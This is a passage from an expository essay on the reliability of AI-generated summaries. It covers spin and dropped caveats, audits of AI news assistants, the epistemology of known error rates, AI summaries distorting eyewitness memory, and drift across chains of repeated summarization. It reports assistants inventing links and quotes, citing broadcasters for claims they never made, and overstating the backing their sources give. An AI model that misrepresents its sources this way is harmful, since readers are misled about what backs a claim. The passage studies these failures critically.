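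The summaries kept the spin, though Yun and colleagues could not tell whether they made it worse. No human readers rated the summaries, and because spin sways models so easily, the models' ratings may exaggerate its effect on people. The models were from 2024 or earlier. Asking a model to look for spin before it rated a treatment cut the effect of spin from 3.4 points to 1.1.

A summary that repeats spin may match the source's wording perfectly, but it cannot give the reader warrant for the conclusion, because the trial did not support it. If an abstract's conclusion goes beyond its results, a good summary should follow the results.

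*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* found possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts. In a trial run, the model used to detect spin wrongly flagged 9% of clean abstracts, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 39%. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model compare sections of the same papers and found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because the article is behind a paywall, therefore tends to start from the stronger claims.

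### Caveats that disappear

Suppose a summary of the Harrow Bay trial matches the faithful version but omits the word "unblinded". The report still supports every claim in the summary, and the summary keeps the "may". But a reader who knows why blinding matters loses a defeater (a reason to doubt the finding) that the report contains.

Support scores cannot detect an omitted caveat because they cover only the claims in the summary. Even a one-sentence summary can score 100%. To detect omissions, an evaluator has to start from the facts in the source and check whether they appear in the summary.

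Models are poor at detecting omissions unless they have a list to work from, because an omission leaves no text for them to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. They tested eight ways of asking models to score the notes. The models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

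Results improved when a model listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, but the results are not favorable to automatic evaluation, since both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

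Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use probabilities instead. They take a source *X* and a finished summary *S*, change one fact in the source to get *X*′, and calculate

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of the summary. If the Harrow Bay report said "double-blind" instead of "unblinded", the faithful summary would become less probable, and Δ would be large. The summary without the word should be affected much less.

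One method uses a language model's probabilities to detect when a summary omits a fact. It was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a particular fact and the other omitted it. The method identified the summary with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that only compared texts. However, rewording the source also changed the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the rate to about 60%.

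Both methods need someone to decide which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same facts by importance, the models' agreement was barely better than chance until they received written criteria. The choice can be subtle outside medicine too. In a case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on judicial work, a summary correctly reported that a supreme court had found a mortgage contract void but left out the court's rebuttal. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. The summary would be enough for someone who only wanted to know the outcome, but a lawyer who wanted to use the ruling in another case would also need the rebuttal.

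### What a summary has to keep

A summary has to omit some qualifications to be shorter than its source, and people omit things too. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinical notes written by people with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the set they analysed, and some notes had turned a doctor's "I think" into a definite diagnosis. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), journalists tend to play down the certainty of findings in abstracts but overstate findings from limitations sections.

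Models may stay closer to their sources than people do. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), summaries by five models all scored above human-written ones when checkers accepted only the source as evidence. Some of the information people added was true, and on science news the human summaries did better when checkers could also consult the web. These scores measure whether claims are supported, though, so a model could score well and still drop caveats.

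Some hedges are just habit, and removing them does little harm, as when a speaker says "I guess" in every other sentence. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mostly removed conversational hedges and left the formal ones.

A reader can judge whether a hedge matters by asking whether the author would have left it out if the evidence had been better. Suppose one researcher writes "may" about 90% of weak findings and 10% of strong ones. A reader who initially thought a finding equally likely to be weak or strong should, after seeing "may", put the chance that it is weak at 90%. If another researcher writes "may" about every finding, the reader's estimate should stay at 50%. The "may" in the Harrow Bay paper is informative because the researchers had specific reasons for it.

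Giving those reasons is often better than relying on the hedge. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) cites earlier research showing that general readers often have trouble distinguishing claims that one thing may cause another from claims that the two are associated. A specific reason, such as "Patients knew which treatment they were getting", is harder to misread. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asks for three things when evidence does not establish a cause: an admission that it doesn't, the specific obstacle, and a proposal for further research. A short summary can usually omit the proposal, but readers need to know the obstacle to judge how much doubt is reasonable.

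Labelling caveats can help summaries preserve them. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields and once with the same information in brackets. Models then had to summarize eight notes in 25 words or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved the claim's standing 56% of the time with labels and 41% without them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 30% and 14% of the time. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Real summaries seldom have to be this compressed, but an author who wants a caveat preserved might do well to label it.

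A summary must keep any fact that would noticeably lower its reader's confidence in the conclusion or change what they do. Leaving such a fact out makes the reader more confident than the source justifies. Which facts matter depends on the reader, since "unblinded" means a lot to a doctor and perhaps nothing to a patient, who would need a few words of explanation. Keeping these facts does not necessarily make a summary longer. "Harrow Bay researchers found that the drug speeds recovery" and "One unblinded trial suggests the drug may help adults" are both nine words long.

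## What citations add and what a reader may believe

A reader who suspects that a summary has dropped a caveat can check the source if the summary identifies it. AI search products include links in their answers partly for this reason. How much a link helps depends on what it leads to and whether readers open it.

### What a citation can do

A citation identifies whose word the reader is taking. Someone who reads "Harrow Bay researchers found" can draw on what they already know about that hospital and knows where to direct a challenge. Naming the source in the text is enough for this, even without a link, but a wrong name does harm, as in the miscredited summary.

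A link also lets the reader check the claim. Someone who opens the Harrow Bay report and finds the relevant sentence no longer depends on the model for that claim, because they have the researchers' own word for it. They can therefore have better grounds for believing it than even a very accurate summarizer could provide.

Readers who never open a link still benefit when other people check the source. If a newspaper misreports the trial, the researchers may complain, and the newspaper can correct the article for everyone who reads it afterwards. Errors in AI answers are harder to correct this way, because repeating a search almost never gives the same overview, so there is no shared text to correct.

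A link that the reader hasn't opened can be some evidence that a claim has support, but only if the summarizer links supported claims more often than unsupported ones. Suppose that 89% of a summarizer's claims have support, and that it links 95% of its supported claims and 90% of its unsupported ones. A reader who sees a link should then be about 89.5% confident that the source supports the claim, up from 89%. If the summarizer linked only 10% of its unsupported claims, the reader should be almost 99% confident.

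### Links that do not back the claim

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI news answers, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the assistants' free versions in May and June 2025. The main percentages cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?"

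The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers. In those cases the cited page did not contain the claim, or the answer gave no source or contained a statement about its sources that was false or impossible to check. 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, and 14% lacked important context. Some answers had more than one of these problems.

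| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total number of issues. Without it, the average share of answers with any significant issue would be about 34%, and the share with significant sourcing issues about 18%. Yet Gemini was no less accurate than the others. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, so a reader who judged them only on accuracy would have found little difference between them.

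Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to other sources or to none. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its answer to CBC News and gave five links, none of them to CBC. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to this request only by naming the broadcaster. People who ask without such a request might see fewer false credits.

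Perplexity included nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT in its answer to a question about the "Gulf of America", but used only three of them. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". Three of the assistants produced links to pages that had never existed, some apparently on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed them would think it had quietly deleted articles.

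Quotation marks were also unreliable. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. Perplexity gave three quotes in an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, two of which seem to be invented. The third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which keeps most of the meaning but attributes words to her that she didn't use.

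Perplexity also found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. The site had made no such claim, so a reader who trusts it would have mistaken a lack of coverage for a denial.

A claim can match the page it cites and still lack warrant. Copilot's response to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, but the BBC article it cited had reported such a trial in 2006. Perplexity's response repeated claims about Tesla's unpopularity from a satirical column without identifying it as satire. A checker who only compared these claims with the cited pages might have passed both.

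The results showed signs of progress since December 2024, when the BBC tested the same four assistants. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. The comparison may understate the improvement because the earlier round used mostly paid versions. The number of answers with no direct link fell from 25 to 1. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

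All of these assistants are now out of date. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October figures. The study also did not compare the assistants' answers with answers written by people, and the journalists knew they were judging AI's treatment of their own employers' work.

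In an earlier and simpler test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original among the first three results. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the tools usually guessed when they could not answer accurately. Some invented links, and some linked to syndicated or copied versions, which may contain the right words but name the wrong source. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones, and licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee that publishers would be cited correctly.

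### Truer answers with weaker links

Accuracy and sourcing can also move in opposite directions as a product changes. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the AI company Oumi, at the request of the New York Times, sent Google questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with an answer key. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each AI Overview gave the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each claim.

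Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for its overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Oumi could compare the two on 158 questions.

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of those correct answers with an unsupported claim also rose, from about 42% to about 60%. The gain in accuracy is only about eight answers, so it could be chance. The number of answers that were correct but not fully supported rose by about 30, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A larger run of 1,609 questions on Gemini 3 gave similar results, with 91% of overviews correct but only 39% both correct and fully supported.

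As in the FACTS tests, the newer model may have learned more facts and answered from training, while the links came from a search that found something related. A reader who believes such an answer has a true belief, and the product's track record may give good grounds for it. But the reader can't follow the links to anyone who established the fact.

By Webb's figures, about 94% of supported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about 88% of unsupported claims. So a link that doesn't support its sentence is only a weak sign that the overview's main answer is wrong.

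Under Oumi's standard, a single unsupported claim makes the whole overview fail, so overviews with more claims are more likely to fail. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being supported, 51% of overviews with three claims would pass, but only 41% of those with four. One additional claim per overview could therefore account for most of the drop from 52% to 38%.

In the larger run, 33% of claims had no support, against 11% in Xu and colleagues' study. Oumi's questions were harder, and Oumi compared each claim only with the passages Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched whole pages. Webb concedes that Google may use other text from the same pages, or sources it doesn't show. But a reader who follows a link lands on the linked passage, so Oumi's narrower test is closer to what a quick check would find.

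Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and said it preferred its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. This answers the objection about errors in the answer key but not the one about resemblance, since the corrected questions are just as unlike ordinary searches.

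Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's post advertises that platform. Oumi had not released HallOumi++, so outsiders could not repeat the judging. The hand check Webb describes covered only 25 correct overviews. None of this shows that the figures are wrong. These problems should also affect the comparison between the two Gemini versions less than the absolute rates, because the same judge assessed both versions.

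### What a known error rate does to belief

Suppose a reader knows that AI Overviews make unsupported claims about one time in nine, and has one open that summarizes the Harrow Bay trial. There seems to be a simple argument for doubting all of it:

1. Summaries of this kind make unsupported claims at a known rate.
2. Nothing in the text marks which claims those are.
3. So the reader has a reason to doubt every claim in the summary.

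The argument does not establish how much doubt is reasonable. On a strict reading, the error rate defeats the warrant for each claim, so the reader should believe no claim without checking it. On a milder reading, the reader should only be less confident in every claim.

Lotteries give the strict reading some appeal. Someone who holds one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery can be 99.9% confident of losing, yet many philosophers deny that she knows she has lost before she hears the result. If those odds aren't enough for knowledge, eight in nine surely isn't either. But the ticket holder has only the odds to go on. The reader of a summary usually has more, because when the summarizer works properly, a claim appears in the summary because it appears in the source.

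Another argument for the strict reading relies on what philosophers call safety. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) explains that, for Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. If a summarizer's errors are scattered at random, any of its claims could easily have been wrong, so the reader doesn't know any of them to be true. But if nearly all its errors concern fast-moving news, a claim about where somebody was born may be safe even though the overall error rate is high.

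As a rule about reasonable belief, the strict reading excludes too much. Under it, doctors could not reasonably believe medical articles, which also misreport many of their sources, and a summarizer that gets one claim in a hundred wrong would be treated the same as one that gets half wrong. In the earlier example, a blue light on the widget meant that its looking blue was no longer a reason to think it was blue. If someone learns only that one widget in nine is lit this way, looking blue is still a reason, though a weaker one.

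The milder reading is closer to the truth, but a reader shouldn't lower their confidence in every claim by the same amount. The text may not mark the bad claims, but the reader often knows other things that bear on them. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants had the most trouble with stories that changed quickly, had complicated timelines or mixed fact with opinion. A reader should lower their confidence more for these than for a simple fact that has been stable for years.

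A specific citation failure matters more to a reader judging a claim than any general failure rate. If the link beside "the drug may shorten recovery" leads to an article about train seats, the reader loses the support the summary offered for that claim. The claim may still be true, as Oumi's results suggest, but the reader can no longer accept it on the researchers' word.

Vardi and Sedoc propose a way to look for fragile outputs when nobody can check the answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it, add details and move it to related situations. A recommendation that flips when the question is merely reordered is labeled "no warrant", while one that stays the same through every variation is labeled "strong warrant". In their tests, recommendations with stronger labels tended to match what people agreed on. A reader could use the simplest part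 of this method by asking for the same summary several times and distrusting any claim that doesn't appear every time. Consistency proves little, though, because a summarizer that always deletes "may" would also pass.

A reader can believe each of 13 claims with 89% confidence and still expect one or two of them to lack support. Philosophers discuss a similar case as the preface paradox. An author who has checked every sentence of a book believes each of them, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Most people think the author is being modest and don't find the two beliefs confused.

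At today's measured accuracy rates, a reader may reasonably believe most of what an overview says about simple matters, without claiming to know it. That reader can fairly tell a friend that "apparently the drug may shorten recovery," but needs to check the report before telling a patient.

### When a check is worth the trouble

The patient matters because a mistake would cost more. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong claim and *c* the cost of checking. If the reader would otherwise act on the claim, checking pays when

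*pdL* > *c*.

Suppose a summarizer's claims are wrong 11% of the time, and a two-minute check catches 90% of the errors. A mistake about a television schedule might waste ten minutes, so checking saves about one minute on average and isn't worth it. A mistake about a flight time might waste a whole day, so the same check saves more than two hours on average, even though the reader has the same evidence in both cases.

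Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge itself or only action, though both sides would tell the traveller to check. Jason Stanley argues that, on the same evidence, a person can know something when little depends on it but not when a great deal does. Others hold that the evidence alone settles what she knows, and that high stakes only give her a reason to look again before acting.

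Good citations make checking faster. A link that opens at the right sentence may take 20 seconds to check, and a link to a 90-page report may take half an hour. Padding slows checking, since a reader who wants to verify a claim about the Gulf of America may first have to read about the mumps outbreak. An invented link wastes the reader's time and provides no source to compare with the claim.

A falling error rate also gives readers less reason to check. If only 1% of claims were wrong, looking up the flight would still be worthwhile, but many checks that are worthwhile at 11% would not be. Readers could then reasonably check less, and they would be less likely to find any remaining errors.

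### How far readers trust and check

Many readers seem to trust summaries more than the error rates justify. The EBU's report cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. No summarizer tested so far has been accurate enough to deserve complete trust. The report also cites a US survey in which only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

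A minority of people say they would follow the links. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports a survey of UK internet users by the polling company Ipsos. Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one link to a media site in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. Ipsos ran the survey for the AOP, a trade body for publishers, which has an interest in showing that AI keeps readers away from its members' sites.

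These figures probably overstate how much checking goes on. They record what people said they would do, and someone who clicks a link may just want to read more. A click also doesn't show that the reader found the relevant sentence in the source and compared it with the summary. But skipping the links can be sensible, as it was for the television schedule.

Readers who don't open links may still use them to decide what to believe. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a companion article, reports that people's trust in an AI answer follows the news brands it cites. That is reasonable if the brand made the claim. But when Gemini credited CBC with statements that CBC's own staff could not find, the citation probably made those statements more convincing. AI summaries can also damage trust in a source that reported everything correctly. In the BBC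 research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### When the reader saw it happen

Some readers witnessed the events a summary describes, which gives them a better way to check it than a link. An employee may read the summary of a meeting he attended, or a police officer may read a report that software drafted from her body camera footage. Employers and police forces may count on such readers to catch mistakes, hoping that their memory provides an independent check.

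Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, give reasons to doubt this. They first tested how well models summarize video. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes two animated clips of about 25 seconds in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, in response to a prompt asking for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words.

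Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average they left out about half of the central details, and 19 of them didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Some added people or vehicles that were not in the video. The test used only two short clips, two models and one request, so it can't show how often video summaries go wrong in general, and Flash-Lite is a small model. But the collision is the main event in the clip, and a summary that omits it is of little use.

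The researchers then ran a memory experiment, with 328 people in the final analysis. Participants watched one of the clips, came back one or two days later, read a summary and took a test with two possible answers to each question. Among people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% remembered it correctly. Among those whose summary named the wrong one, only 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the scene in general, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it took place by day or by night. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that it made no difference whether the researchers said an AI or a person had written the summary, and that people who trusted AI less were no less likely to be misled.

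Sim and colleagues made the misleading summaries by editing AI-generated text so that it named the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows how a small, plausible error can affect a witness. It does not show whether people who read one of the summaries that omitted the collision would forget that it had happened, though that seems unlikely.

As a rough model of the two percentages, suppose that some participants remember the sign firmly, some guess, and the rest answer whatever the summary said. The last group is right in one condition and wrong in the other, so it accounts for the whole gap of 38.8 points. On this model, about 39% went along with the summary, 33% guessed and 28% remembered. The model doesn't show whether the summary replaced a memory or supplied an answer to people who had never noticed the sign. Psychologists have argued about this since Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues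 ran a very similar experiment with slides of a stop sign and a yield sign in the 1970s. Either way, people who went along with the summary are no longer independent witnesses to the sign.

Suppose one such detail in ten is wrong, and an eyewitness who has read the summary approves a detail whenever it matches what they now remember. On the experiment's figures, they would approve 83.6% of the correct details and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Their approval should therefore raise confidence in a detail from 90% to only about 93%. Their objections would be little more informative, since only about 23% of the details they rejected would be wrong.

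But participants in the experiment were not looking for mistakes, and people who look for them may do better. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or misleading. The misleading report harmed readers' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors in the report, or watching body camera footage, largely reduced the harm.

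The footage helps because the report cannot change it. Notes that an officer writes from memory before she opens the summary have the same advantage. She can then compare two accounts that did not influence each other and watch the recording where they disagree.

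## What happens when summaries are summarized again

Models often summarize text that is already a summary. A press office might condense the Harrow Bay report for journalists, a newspaper condense the press release, a search engine condense the article, and an assistant fit the result into a morning briefing. The reader of that briefing is four steps away from the report. Research agents also summarize summaries, because the lead model writes its report from what the subsidiary models condensed. Most error rates measured so far cover a single step.

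Philosophers have written less about such chains than about one speaker and one hearer. Martini (2017), in *Hearsay viewed through the lens of trust, reputation and coherence*, observes that epistemologists say little about hearsay, even though much of what teachers tell their pupils is hearsay. Two English writers did discuss it in the 1690s.

### Locke's rule and Hooper's arithmetic

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but not a copy of a copy. He thought the rule was sound in general. A credible person's testimony about something they know is good evidence, a second person's report of that testimony is weaker, and a third person's report of the second's is weaker still. Locke was arguing against people who thought a claim more certain because writers had repeated it for centuries, and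 he held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original".

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), an anonymous essay that scholars later attributed to George Hooper, is an attempt to calculate how fast evidence weakens as a report passes from person to person. If a reporter who is five-sixths credible brings news of a £1,200 gift, the news is worth £1,000. If a second, equally credible reporter passes on the first one's word, it is worth five-sixths of £1,000, or about £833. If each reporter's credibility is 100/106, each retelling reduces the value by the same proportion as a year's discount at 6% interest. After twelve such reporters, the report has about an even chance of being true.

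Hooper thought written copies preserved credibility far better. If each copy retains 100/101 of the previous one's credibility and lasts a century, a text takes about 70 successive copies, or 7,000 years, to lose half its credibility. But in this scheme the loss depends on the number of copies, not the time elapsed, and software can pass a document through a dozen summaries in minutes.

Hume raised the same worry about ancient history in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. If every new copy weakened the evidence, people would one day have no reason to believe that Julius Caesar existed, which he found absurd. He answered that the links in the chain are all alike, since each depends on the honesty and care of printers and copyists, so people pass from one to the next without weighing each. This explains why people keep believing, but it doesn't obviously show that they should. Coady reads Hume as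 a reductionist about testimony as a whole and considers that position untenable. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, uses Hume's discussion of history to argue that he was not a reductionist.

On either reading, Hume's answer suits copying better than summarizing. A printer tries to reproduce every word, and a reader who knows how one printer works knows roughly how they all work. A summarizer has to leave out most of the words, and the next summarizer cannot tell what was left out.

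### A better formula

Hooper's multiplication gives the chance that no relay has made a mistake. This differs from the chance that the final claim is true, because a later relay can undo an earlier mistake. A model that receives the name "Zac Goldwin" might write "Zac Goldsmith" because its training included the real candidate, or it might happen to tone down an exaggeration while rewording it. If the product were the chance of truth, repeating any claim enough times would make it almost certainly false.

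Let *a* be the chance that a passed-on claim is true if the received one was, and *b* the chance that it is true if the received one was not. The chance that the claim is true after *n* steps is then

*P*(*n*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*P*(*n* − 1).

The table uses *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10.

| Steps | Multiplying 0.95 | Source's claim true | Source's claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
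| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As steps are added, multiplication gives a probability that approaches zero, while the better formula gives one that approaches *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), or 0.67. That limit depends only on the relays, so after 50 steps a claim is about equally likely to be true whether the source was right or wrong.

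*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) examines chains of reasons. In one example, a person fears that a snake is under the bed because a neighbour said it had escaped. The neighbour heard this from the police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. As such a chain grows, the probability of its conclusion depends less on where the chain began and more on how well each link supports the next. The book is named after this effect. Atkinson and Peijnenburg defend even endless chains of probable reasons against the usual objections, so their conclusion is not sceptical.

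The gap between the last two columns of the table measures how much the final claim still depends on the source. It equals (*a* − *b*)ⁿ, which is 0.44 after five steps, 0.20 after ten and 0.04 after twenty. A relay with *a* and *b* both at 0.95 would produce true claims 95% of the time, however long the chain, but it would do so whatever the source had found, like the model that guessed the Harrow Bay figures. A long chain can therefore satisfy the first-link principle, because somebody at the start knew the claim was true, even though almost none of that person's warrant reaches the final summary.

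*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves the same result for AI agents that pass along a yes-or-no vote. Each lossy step shrinks the vote's tilt towards the right answer by the same factor, so a chain helps only if some step adds new evidence.

Summaries can also drop a claim altogether, which the formula leaves out. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) models word of mouth as a chain in which each person may stay silent, with a probability that can depend on the message, and then nobody further along hears anything. If each summarizer keeps 90% of the positive trial results it receives and 70% of the negative ones, 59% of the positive results and 17% of the negative ones remain after five steps. A reader would then see about seven positive results for every two negative ones, even if the original results were evenly split and no summary misstated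 any of them.

### Passing a text from model to model

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections and mostly two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each version, another model checked what share of its facts the original text supported.

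One news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock. The number stayed the same, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout.

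Chains through French preserved facts much better than chains through Thai. In the hardest setting, each round went through four other languages, and different models did different translations. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only 5.4% of the facts. Multiplying by about 0.943 at each translation, which happens to be Hooper's 100/106, gives the same result. But the share was still 4% after 100 rounds, when multiplication would have brought it almost to zero. The better formula predicts that the share levels off above zero, though a lenient checker could also produce this pattern.

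These were small models doing a task that makes drift likely. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on a task closer to summarizing. Each model in a chain received a message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next one. The first message was an invented 195-word news article about library renovations, and the researchers tracked 26 of its details through 100 chains of 100 steps.

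On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived to the end of the chain. The name of the city survived in every chain. Percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared early, with half-lives of one to three steps. Hedges had the shortest half-life, at one step. Details such as a councilman's argument that the budget was likely to increase were lost. The articles shrank to about 50 words, mostly through deletion, so a checker looking only for unsupported claims might have found little wrong with them.

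The losses also came early. About two-thirds of the details were gone after 20 steps, which is roughly what a 5% risk per detail per step would produce. If every detail had continued to face that risk, a chain would have kept only about 0.1 details after 100 steps instead of 8.8. This is probably because the risk differs between details. Whatever makes the model keep the city's name in one step also makes it keep the name in the next, so a single value of *a* is too high for hedges and too low for names.

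In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative ("might be considered") to absolute. The versions were initially spread over 4.8 points on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, the spread was 0.6 points, and all ten versions were near 4.4. The tentative versions had become more assertive and the absolute ones less so, so a reader of the final texts could hardly tell which claims had started as guesses and which as certainties.

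Psychologists have run such chains with people since Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932. Ghafouri and Ferrara summarize the findings: retellings become simpler and more alike, expressed doubt fades, emotional content is more likely to survive, and claims lose their attribution. Chains of models lost detail, doubt and attribution too, but they muted emotion. They also toned down overconfident texts, whereas human chains usually drift in one direction. People in these experiments have typically retold a story from memory, while a model has the previous version in front of it. The models' loss of detail is therefore harder to excuse, though the instruction to pass on only the important parts accounts for some of it.

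A good model loses very little when it is told to pass on everything. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve facts through six relays in five formats, from free prose to labelled fields. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format, and making each relay analyse the brief first changed this by less than two percentage points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% survived. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that such collapses occur when each stage has to transform the content or the relay is weak. Summarizing requires transforming the content, so 97.3% is closer to a best case for repeated summaries.

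Faithful relays also preserve errors. In some of the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no relay could have corrected the error. In the formula, *b* was close to zero.

Where a long chain ends up also depends on the model. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran six models through chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 texts, and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They did not measure truth. They fitted a line to each property,

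final value = *I* + *s* × initial value,

which has the same form as the formula for *P*(*n*) and settles at *I*/(1 − *s*). All the fitted lines implied such a level. The pull towards it was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning and strongest when they had to continue it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. A single step did not always reveal where a chain was heading. On one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

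### Agents that condense their own memory

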